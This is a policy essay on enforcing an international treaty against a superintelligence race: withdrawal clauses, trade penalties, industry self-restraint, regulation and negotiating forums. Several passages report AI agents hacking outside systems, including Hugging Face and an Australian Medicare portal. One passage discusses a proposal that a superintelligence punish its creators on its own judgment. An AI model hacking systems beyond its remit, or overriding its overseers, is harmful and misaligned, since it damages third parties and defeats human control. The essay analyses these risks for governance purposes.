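The NPT makes leaving harder, at least on paper. A state must give the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe the "extraordinary events" that have endangered its supreme interests. Bunn and Rhinelander explain in *NPT Withdrawal* that American and Soviet negotiators required notice to the Council so that it could act before a withdrawal took effect. In their view, the Council can forbid a withdrawal that threatens peace, or attach conditions to it.

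In March 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it suspended the notice a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its plutonium programme for nearly a decade. International inspectors left the country on 31 December 2002, and ten days later North Korea announced its withdrawal, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*. It argued that its 1993 notice had only one day left to run. The Security Council did nothing, because China insisted on negotiations.

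The Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006, three years and nine months after it left the treaty. Five days after the test, the Council banned sales of heavy weapons, nuclear technology and luxury goods to the country and froze the assets of people in the weapons programme (United Nations, 2006). It also demanded that North Korea rejoin the treaty, but North Korea never did.

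Later sanctions did more damage. *N. Korean GDP contracted by 3.5 percent in 2017* (Winter, 2018) reports that North Korea's economy shrank by that amount in the year of the toughest sanctions, while exports fell by a third. But sanctions need the cooperation of the country's main trading partners, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored them (CSIS, *Russia's Veto*, 2024). Arms sales to Russia and trade with China have since helped the economy recover. *Arms Sales to Russia and Trade With China Drive North Korea's Economic Recovery* (Jones) cites an estimate of 3.5% growth in 2025, which took output above its 2017 level. North Korea is still very poor, with an income per person of about one twenty-eighth of South Korea's.

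North Korea also has the weapons it wanted. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that it has assembled around 60 warheads and has material for at least 30 more. North Korea has faced far heavier penalties than the United States did, but mostly for building bombs, and only once it had one. The United States was preparing to attack its reactor in 1994, but after 2006 the same attack would have risked nuclear retaliation.

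### The ozone treaty

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, which screens out harmful ultraviolet light. The treaty, which every country has joined, restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and dozens of related substances.

The treaty penalised countries that stayed out by restricting their trade with members. UNEP's *Article 4*, the current text of the trade rules, required members to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. Members also had to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals and stop subsidising the export of factories. The rules depend more on what a country does than on whether it has signed. A non-member can be exempted if it meets the limits and submits its data. A member that rejects the limits on one chemical is treated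 as a non-member for that chemical.

The treaty also rewarded poorer countries for joining. Those that used little of the chemicals had ten extra years to meet the original limits, and a fund agreed in 1990 has paid out billions of dollars to help them switch to alternatives. China and India had stayed out of the 1987 treaty, but China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Members have phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites a 2022 assessment that the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Weather still causes bad years. The 2026 Antarctic hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, but a scientist quoted by NOAA (2026) estimated that it could have been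 one to two million square miles larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000.

The treaty has helped the climate too. In 2016 its members agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that spare the ozone layer but trap heat. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) estimates that this will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100, more than the roughly 0.2°C that would be avoided by keeping every current Paris pledge.

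The treaty's main weakness is that its limits exempt chemicals used as raw materials for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that negotiators allowed this because they assumed only 0.5% of these chemicals would escape. The true figure is now about 3.6%, and this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. At current rates, the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years. An AI treaty that exempted smaller training runs could have the same problem.

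It is hard to say how much of the success came from the trade bans, because the ozone problem was unusually easy in other ways. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could develop and sell substitutes. An American government analysis in the 1980s estimated that cutting CFCs would bring the United States benefits, mainly fewer skin cancers, worth dozens of times the cost, even if it acted alone. The United States, the largest producer, therefore had little reason to free ride, and the penalties and payments were needed mainly to bring in other countries.

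### When a treaty enforces itself

There is no world government to make states keep their promises, so in 1994 the economist Scott Barrett studied self-enforcing agreements, which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

In the earlier ten-country example, where a cut costs 4 and gives every country 1, suppose five countries cut and agree to stop if anyone leaves. The threat is believable because the other four would gain nothing by continuing. A country that left would end up with 0 instead of 1, so it stays. With six members, the threat fails because the remaining five would still gain by continuing, and a country could expect to raise its own gain from 2 to 5 by leaving. The agreement therefore stops at five members, with a total gain for the world of 30, half of what it would be if all ten took part. Barrett similarly found that, in general, a self-enforcing treaty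 tends to have few members or ask little of them where cooperation would help most.

William Nordhaus, another economist, proposed a way around this in 2015. In his climate club, members would adopt a minimum carbon price and put the same tariff on all imports from outsiders. In his model, countries barely cooperated without penalties, but a fairly small tariff could hold a large club together. The tariff also raises money for members, which gives them a reason to impose it. Outsiders might retaliate, though, and the tariffs could conflict with existing trade rules. The G7 group of rich democracies launched a "Climate Club" in 2022 but left out the tariffs.

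The ten-country example shows how a club could grow. Joining costs a country a net 3. Suppose each member also imposes a penalty of 0.5 on every outsider:

| Countries already in the club | Total penalty on each outsider | Net effect of joining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | +1 |
| 9 | 4.5 | +1.5 |

Once the club has more than six members, a country is better off joining than staying out, and each new member raises the penalty on those still outside. A club of four would shrink, because a member that left would save 3 and face penalties of only 1.5.

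Early members therefore need another motive. Someone could pay them, and in this example 10.5 would cover the losses of the first six as they joined. A cheaper solution is for the treaty to take effect only when enough countries have ratified it. If the threshold were eight, nobody would pay anything until eight had joined. Each would then gain 4 from the cuts, and one that left would save 3 but face penalties of 3.5. The Montreal Protocol had such a clause, which required ratification by at least 11 states that together used two-thirds of the chemicals.

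The example assumes that every member can impose the same penalty. If one country could impose a penalty of 3.5 by itself, it could bring in all the others without waiting for a club to form.

### Who could penalise whom over AI

The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea dominate the supply chain for AI chips, with South Korea making most of the memory. A country such as Brazil would probably lose more by being cut off from their chips than it would gain by staying out of a treaty on frontier AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold well over half the world market for cloud computing. They could cut off a customer within a day, whereas a ban on chip exports doesn't affect chips that a country already has.

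More states can use access to their markets as leverage. The European Union, for example, could bar companies based in countries outside the treaty from selling AI services to its 450 million people. Deciding what else to ban would be harder. Parties to the Montreal Protocol had to consider banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with the chemicals, and in 1993 they decided that this wasn't feasible. AI now contributes to so many goods and services that banning everything a country outside the treaty made with it would nearly end trade with that country.

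Withholding safety research would be a poor penalty. If members withheld a method for keeping AI systems under control, an outsider would be more likely to cause a disaster that also harmed the members. The Montreal Protocol avoids this mistake because its restrictions on non-members exempt technology that helps them reduce their emissions. It would work better for members to share safety research with everyone, perhaps with extra help for states that joined.

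If the United States and China both supported a treaty, these penalties and rewards would probably bring in most other countries. They would have much less effect on the United States and China themselves. If the United States stood to lose 30 in the example by giving up superintelligence, the other nine countries could not outweigh that loss, because they could impose a total penalty of only 4.5.

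The United States also controls many of the penalties and rewards. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could in principle restrict what they sell to American companies, but all three rely on American military support. If the EU would not give up a trade deal to defend the Paris Agreement, it might hesitate to start a larger dispute over AI.

The United States has already used much of its leverage over China. Export controls deny Chinese companies the best American chips, so threatening to withhold those chips adds little. A treaty could relax the controls as a reward for compliance, but this would give China more of the computing power that worries American officials. China can also retaliate. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need. It suspended those controls after Trump and Xi met later that month.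 Each country can evidently hurt the other's economy, but doing so would considerably damage its own.

The threat that a rival will start racing too may do more to keep a state in a treaty than any trade penalty. In the earlier two-state race, with a 5% risk of losing control, mutual restraint is worth 20 to each state, racing alone is worth 45 and a mutual race is worth about −26. A state that cheats therefore gains only if its rival fails to respond in time. If the chance of a timely response is above about 35%, cheating is worth less than restraint, even without sanctions. At a 1% risk of losing control, that threshold rises to about 93%, because a mutual race is much less dangerous.

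### A winner that nobody can punish

These penalties work only if other states can still hurt the cheater. A state with a decisive lead in AI might be able to make its own substitutes for imports, which would make the threat of tariffs useless. It might also be able to defeat cyberattacks and perhaps disarm its rivals.

The objection is weaker if AI advances gradually. A leading state that still needed Dutch chipmaking machines and foreign customers could lose access to both, and its rivals' nuclear weapons might still deter it. But the main reason for a treaty against racing to superintelligence is the chance that a lead would be decisive, so the treaty can't rely on punishing the winner.

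Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests that a superintelligence could itself punish creators who broke the rules. He wants a broad public agreement that anyone who gains an advantage by breaking AI rules should suffer a more than proportionate penalty. A superintelligence that shared human values would know about the agreement, probably from its training data, and would refuse to reward its creators or would punish them. The creators would expect this, so they would have less reason to cheat. The agreement would be a request to future AI systems to uphold whatever rules had broad support, and would not set those rules.

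A good reason to make the penalty more than proportionate is that a cheater might escape it. If cheating gains a state 100 and the penalty is also 100, a state with a 50% chance of escaping punishment still expects to gain 50. The penalty has to be above 200 to deter cheating, and above 1,000 if the chance of punishment is only 10%.

Manheim's proposal needs no inspectors and is meant to work when ordinary penalties no longer do. Its weakness is that the government that broke the treaty would also build the AI meant to punish it. A government that cheated to gain power would presumably try to build an obedient system, which would have no reason to punish it. Manheim accepts that this could happen but argues that it would be disastrous for the creators, because they could not trust an AI that ignored earlier commitments. But a government might trust an obedient system more than one that might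 turn on it. If the system did punish its creators and they couldn't stop it, they would have lost control of it, even if the punishment was fair. Manheim says only that the agreement would shift incentives "at least marginally," which seems about right. Governments would give up little by making such an agreement, but they should not rely on it.

The remaining option is to stop a cheating state before it finishes the training run. Daley argues that detecting a prohibited run after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning." He wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and how to respond, starting with stricter inspections and going as far as suspending access to each other's markets.

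Penalties deter cheating better when states can respond quickly. Suppose a secret training run takes 100 days and inspectors have a 1% chance of discovering it each day. If other states need 30 days to respond effectively, inspectors have to discover it in the first 70 days, and they have about a 50% chance of doing so. That is enough to deter cheating in the two-state race with a 5% risk of losing control. If the response takes 90 days, the chance falls to about 10%, which is far too low to deter it. The Security Council took more than three years to impose sanctions on North Korea, and the United States and China could each veto sanctions against themselves.

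An AI treaty would need a stricter exit clause for the same reason. A year's notice is little help if a departing state can prepare its training run in the meantime and start it on the day it leaves. After North Korea's exit from the NPT, a UN panel recommended that a notice of withdrawal trigger immediate inspections, and Germany proposed that equipment and know-how acquired through membership stay under safeguards forever. Both proposals would suit an AI treaty. Under the second, inspectors could keep checking the chips that a state had bought as a member. But such terms would make governments more reluctant to sign, especially the two with the most chips, and a state determined to leave could still expel the inspectors.

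## Governments and companies: who would decide and who would carry it out

A state that joined an AI treaty would be making promises about chips and training runs that mostly belong to private companies. The superpowers rarely had this problem with nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, only the US government could own fissile material in the country, a rule that lasted until 1964. Companies still did much of the work. DuPont, a chemical company, built and ran the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. But the government decided what to make, and it owned the missiles it later agreed to limit.

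In climate policy, states make pledges, while power companies, airlines and other businesses produce most of the emissions. The European Union uses permits to connect its pledges to what businesses emit. Since 2005, power stations and large factories have had to hand over one permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, or pay a fine. Officials can set the number of permits without knowing much about how a factory works, and they can calculate a power station's emissions from the fuel it burns.

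Officials who regulate frontier AI have much less information to work with, because the companies that build the models also run most of the tests of what they can do. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a January essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, ranked AI companies just behind authoritarian governments as a source of risk, partly because they "have the greatest expertise" in using their models.

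### How a treaty reaches a company

A treaty generally binds the states that join it, and each state then has to bind its own companies by law. To limit training runs, a government would need laws requiring companies to get a licence for large runs and to report what they train and what goes wrong. It would also have to let inspectors, some of them foreign, into private buildings.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how long it can take to apply a treaty to private companies. It covers private chemical plants because many ingredients of poison gas have ordinary uses. The United States ratified it in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the necessary law until October 1998, and American companies began declaring their plants only in 2000, about three years late. A similar delay would do more damage to an AI treaty, because its limit on training runs could be badly out of date before companies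 began reporting.

The United States has few of the necessary laws so far. California and New York already require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and test results, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A presidential order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is voluntary and that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. China has more to build on because it has required companies to register many public generative AI services since 2023, but limiting training runs would require much more than registration.

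Daley adds that chip makers, cloud providers, export-control offices and intelligence agencies would carry out much of an agreement, each with its own secrets and incentives. Treaty partners who relied on reports would therefore depend on the honesty of several organizations. If a company told its government about 80% of its violations, and the government passed on 80% of those, the partners would hear about only 64% of the violations.

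### Companies acting together

Companies could also restrain themselves without waiting for governments. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI could improve faster than anyone's ability to control it, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself.

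One early version of the letter had 1,171 signatures, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported a higher total the next day. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, in a statement quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (Mowshowitz). John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted AI companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

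On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

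Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed him. The four biggest AI labs took nine hours to endorse a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

According to Saunders's *AIPolitics 29* (2026), David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, told AI companies that they were the frontier and should stop pretending they needed permission to slow down, and House Speaker Mike Johnson also said safety was the companies' responsibility. Sacks was right that any company can train its models more slowly. But a company that does so alone loses customers to its rivals while the danger stays about the same. Axios describes this as a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). To escape it, the companies have to agree to slow down together, which may be illegal.

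#### The competition-law problem

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution-control equipment, and they settled the case that year. AI companies that agreed to hold back a model would have a better motive, but it may not protect them. In 1978 an engineers' society told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Court rejected this defence and said that making exceptions for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the law.

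Amodei accepts that some of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging" and needs government support. Saunders reported in September that Congress had already written the antitrust bill the companies wanted, but the AI bill up for a vote that week was about electricity costs.

*Against AI Regulatory Capture* (The Patriot Post, 2026) takes the opposing view that the companies want to suspend antitrust law so they can form a cartel. The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down would save the companies money whether they care about safety or only about profit. Suppose four companies each spend $10 billion on a new model twice a year. If they agree to build only one each per year, each saves $10 billion a year, and customers can't find a better model elsewhere. Congress could reduce the danger by granting only temporary exemptions, and only to agreements that a regulator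 has approved and that don't mention prices. But this would give the government a large role in a supposedly voluntary arrangement.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and a separate internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should then repeat that check, and a committee of independent board members should oversee everyone involved. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

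Trump called the accord "morally binding." Amodei told reporters it was only "a start," while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The accord came less than three weeks after Amodei's call, far sooner than a law would have. But it creates no legal duties, so a company could abandon it at any time. No Chinese developer has signed it, and China could hardly accept it as proof that the United States was keeping a treaty.

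Another objection, which would remain even if every company kept its word, is that unelected executives would decide how much risk everyone else should run. Their boards answer mainly to shareholders, who would collect most of the profit from moving fast and bear only a small share of the harm from any disaster. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

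Governments have given executives a larger role. In June, France invited the heads of AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral AI, to a working lunch with the G7 leaders in Évian, which Tanner and colleagues call unprecedented. It makes sense for leaders to consult the people who know the most about AI, and the G7 leaders kept the power to decide. But leaders can't easily tell when such advice is self-serving unless they also hear from experts who don't work for the companies.

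### States decide and companies carry it out

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace for the frontier as a whole. The law would let the government block risky training. He still opposes a pause, because he thinks it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay the technology's benefits.

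Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), drawing partly on a Reuters report, writes in *AI* that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

The difference between the two waits would become important if AI research sped up. Suppose a company needs 90 days to build each new model and starts only when the wait is over:

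| Time to build a model | Models per year, no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 4.3 |

With the longer wait, a company could build at most about five models a year, however good its AI became at research. The 14-day wait would allow up to 26. But a company could keep working with its older models during the wait, so either limit would be looser than it appears in the table. Someone would also have to decide when a model counted as much stronger.

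A law like this would bind companies that would never volunteer to follow its rules, and voters could replace the politicians who wrote it. It would also give the United States a way to keep a promise to another country. The two main objections are that companies might write the rules for their own benefit and that governments might not know enough to enforce them.

#### The charge of regulatory capture

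Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of its regulation and uses it for its own benefit, often to keep out competitors. Axios reported in December that Sacks had used the term for Amodei's November plan. In October, Sacks had criticised a bill that he said Anthropic had written, because it treated models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his view that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley."

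The arithmetic partly supports him. Running 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million on chips like those in the earlier training example, rented at $2 an hour, which a well-funded start-up can afford. If complying with the rules cost every company $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would lose 0.1% of it, and one with $100 million would lose 20%. Costly rules can therefore protect the leading companies even if nobody intended that.

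People who want much more regulation than Sacks does are also suspicious of the AI companies. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. When Anthropic called in June for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, some sceptics saw it as a business strategy, and Scientific American noted that the call came days after the company filed confidentially to go public. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

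Amodei replies that Anthropic accepts the burdens first. It let in outside evaluators before any law required it and delayed its own model. It also expects the 10²⁵ threshold to affect it more than most of its rivals. A company that only wanted to protect its position would be unlikely to ask that the government be able to block its training. Still, the leader in a race can benefit from a rule that slows everyone equally, so Anthropic's sacrifices don't show that its bill is fair.

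Examining what the rules would do is more useful than examining who proposed them. California reserves the heaviest duties in its law for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A similar revenue floor in a federal law would answer much of Sacks's complaint, but it would leave a gap that widens over time. As costs fall, more start-ups would become frontier developers, able to build models that only the leaders could build a few years earlier, and those below the floor would be exempt from the heaviest duties. That gap is easier to accept in a law aimed at superintelligence than in one aimed at AI-designed pathogens.

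Sacks would prefer product liability, under which a company pays for the harm its products cause, to a system of approvals. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that Europe's strict liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026. Liability would spare small companies a lot of paperwork and give them a reason to find dangers that a regulator might miss. It works badly for catastrophes, because a company can't pay out more than it has. If a model had a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected damage would be $100 billion. A company worth $1 trillion could lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected loss would be only $10 billion. Another country would also want assurance that a dangerous training run would not happen, which a promise of compensation can't provide.

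### What governments find out, and when

In June 2026 an AI agent from the American company OpenAI breached a portal that held data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable." In July the United Nations had held its first dialogue on AI governance for all its member states, including Australia, which did not yet know about the breach.

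A legal deadline for reporting incidents would have helped if OpenAI knew about the breach well before September. If it did not, the law would also have to require companies to monitor their agents, because a company could avoid a deadline that starts at discovery by not looking for problems.

The public heard about the Hugging Face attack much sooner. Axios reports that OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July and said its agents had hacked at least two outside companies. METR published its own investigation in late August. These responses were fairly quick, but they began only after the attack. According to Basu, the New York Times later reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before their models began hacking outside systems. An incident-reporting law would not have revealed those warnings, because there was no incident to report yet. Whistleblower protections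 or evaluators working inside the company might have revealed them.

METR, one such evaluator, saw internal data at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from the public report. The company feared helping its competitors, which is a serious reason, since governments using a treaty to slow the race would also want to keep its methods from spreading. But governments that have only the public report must trust METR on a conclusion that could affect their security. Anthropic also controlled METR's access and could refuse it next time.

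The law could require companies to admit evaluators and let the evaluators send a full, confidential report to a regulator. This would solve the problem for the American government but not for China, which would want to see the same evidence. American officials would be very reluctant to share it.

Access also does little good if nobody acts on what the evaluators find. Amodei cites banking, where some government supervisors work alongside a bank's employees. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had 31 open findings against it. They knew about many of its weaknesses but were slow to make the bank fix them. A regulator would have to act faster at an AI company, where a training run may last a few months.

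The American government does not yet look ready to do so. Tanner and colleagues point out that the June order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of early access to models. It gives only a consultative role to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose AI centre has agreements to test models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of an OpenAI policy blueprint, argues that the obligations in the blueprint have to be met in sequence and depend on prerequisites it leaves unstated. Officials can't compare two companies' safety reports, for example, until someone has decided what both must measure.

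Governments would often decide late and sometimes wrongly with the information they currently get. That doesn't make companies a better choice, because OpenAI's executives reportedly had the warnings and did not act on them. A government should therefore obtain regular access and hire people who can interpret the results before it promises other countries that its companies will comply.

### States certifying one another

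*International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by Robert Trager and co-authors, proposed an international body that would inspect companies' regulators instead of the companies themselves. The body would set minimum standards and certify each jurisdiction whose laws and enforcement met them. States would ban imports of goods that relied on AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to sell those jurisdictions advanced chips.

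Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, which AI Frontiers recommends over nuclear agencies as a model, sets standards and audits national regulators. Individual countries can restrict flights from places that fall short. In 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that Mexico's regulator did not meet the international standards. Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until Mexico regained its top rating more than two years later. Even careful airlines lost business, which gave them a reason to press their government for better regulation.

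Certification would reduce the fear of spying. An American company, for example, would show its secrets to American officials, and foreigners would examine only how those officials did their job. Each state could also write its own laws as long as they met the standard.

But foreign auditors would struggle to notice what a national regulator had missed. Before 2019, regulators around the world relied on the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the agency about the plane's flight-control software. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. An AI regulator would probably depend on companies even more, since engineers have had a century to learn how planes fail and much less time to learn how AI systems do.

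The aviation comparison also fails for the most powerful states. A Mexican airline needs American airports, but a government seeking superintelligence may not need foreign customers. Tanner and colleagues cite a United Nations panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. Few states could afford to stop trading with either. The 2023 proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a country could keep its certificate while its army trained AI outside the certification rules. Certification could therefore greatly raise standards for commercial AI around the world, but it would do little to stop a race between the United States and China.

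### Governments taking over frontier development

A government that owned its country's frontier AI projects could order a training run to stop without waiting for a company's report, and the commercial race between its own companies would end. If both the United States and China owned their projects, an AI treaty would be more like a missile treaty, in which each side limits what it owns.

The American government would probably need Congress to agree, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War. The government would also need the companies' researchers, many of whom might leave. One possible compromise, based on the arrangement with DuPont, is for the government to own the project and a company to run it.

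Nationalising AI companies would end the race between them but could worsen the race between states. Companies sell their products and publicise their results, so foreign governments learn a fair amount about their work. Rival governments would learn less about a secret state project and would be more likely to assume that it was military.

The more serious objection is that this arrangement would give a few people too much power. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse. A government with sole control of the best AI could need far fewer of them and could also watch its citizens much more closely. Katzke and Futerman warn that the people in charge of a winning system could overpower their own country's institutions, and that warning applies most directly to this arrangement.

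Private companies have provided at least a small check on government use of AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then urged their companies to resist similar pressure. The government can also push back. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum that, according to Tanner and colleagues, orders the government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how it uses their products. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic the same month to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing security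 concerns that it did not define.

The Pentagon dispute complicates both objections. Someone worried about unelected executives can complain that a company overruled an elected government on national defence, but someone worried about state power can reply that the company was refusing to help the government spy on the people who had elected it. If companies had to obey safety laws but could still decline particular uses of their models, neither governments nor companies would have complete control. That is a good reason to prefer regulation to a government takeover, even if a takeover would make a treaty simpler to carry out.

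None of this gives people in other countries much say. An American company's agent could reach Australians' health data, but those Australians can't vote out OpenAI's board or the American president. They can influence either only through their own government, which has little power over frontier AI unless it acts with other governments.

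## A United Nations treaty or a deal between Washington and Beijing

Australia would have no part in negotiations between the United States and China, even though an American company's AI agent has already broken into an Australian government portal. It could take part in negotiations at the United Nations, but so could 192 other states, and a few of them could delay an agreement. Willing governments could also write a treaty without the powers that object to it.

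### What the choice of forum changes

Two governments negotiated each of the missile treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union began their first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969 and signed the results in May 1972. New START took about a year to negotiate. With only two parties, each could trade one concession directly for another. But a dispute over something else could block a treaty. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the next missile treaty, SALT II, and the vote never took place.

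A formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the U.S. Senate, whether it is negotiated at the United Nations or directly with Beijing. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but the next president can drop it just as easily.

The climate talks include nearly every state. The parties have never agreed on voting rules, so they decide by consensus, which means that no state formally objects. If each of 193 states were 99% likely to accept a draft, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about 14%. In practice the odds are better, because few governments want to be the only one objecting and a determined chair can sometimes overrule a lone objector. In Cancún in 2010, the Mexican chair declared a climate decision adopted despite Bolivia's objection. A chair would be very unlikely to do that to the United States or China.

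States can sometimes get around a veto by changing forums. In 1996 India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty can't take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and India, the United States and China have not.

Coalitions avoid this problem by leaving out the states that object. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons also works by consensus, and in November 2006 its members failed to agree to open negotiations on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs. Norway hosted willing governments in Oslo three months later, and 107 states adopted a ban in May 2008. The states that joined have destroyed about 1.5 million cluster munitions from their stocks. But the United States, Russia and China never joined.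 Russia has used cluster munitions in Ukraine, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has had less practical effect. Although 122 states voted for it in July 2017, no nuclear-armed state has joined. Its supporters hope it will gradually make the weapons seem shameful.

| Agreement | Who negotiated | Time taken | Important states left out |
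|---|---|---|---|
| First SALT agreements, 1972 | Two powers | 2.5 years | China, Britain and France |
| New START, 2010 | Two powers | About 1 year | China |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Nearly every state, by consensus | 4 years | None at first |
| Cluster munitions ban, 2008 | A coalition | 15 months | United States, Russia, China |
| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | A coalition, by vote | Under 4 months | All nine nuclear-armed states |

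The nuclear ban was the quickest to negotiate partly because the states with the strongest objections didn't take part, but it doesn't bind them. A coalition treaty on frontier AI would have the same weakness. The UN panel estimates that the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, so a treaty among all other countries would cover only about 10% of that power. It could still govern how its members' police and armies use AI, and which AI products they let into their markets.

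A deal between the two powers would cover the other 90%, but 191 UN members would have no say in it. That would be unfair, and it could also become a practical problem, because a government left out of the deal might feel free to host the data centres the deal restricts.

### The United Nations track

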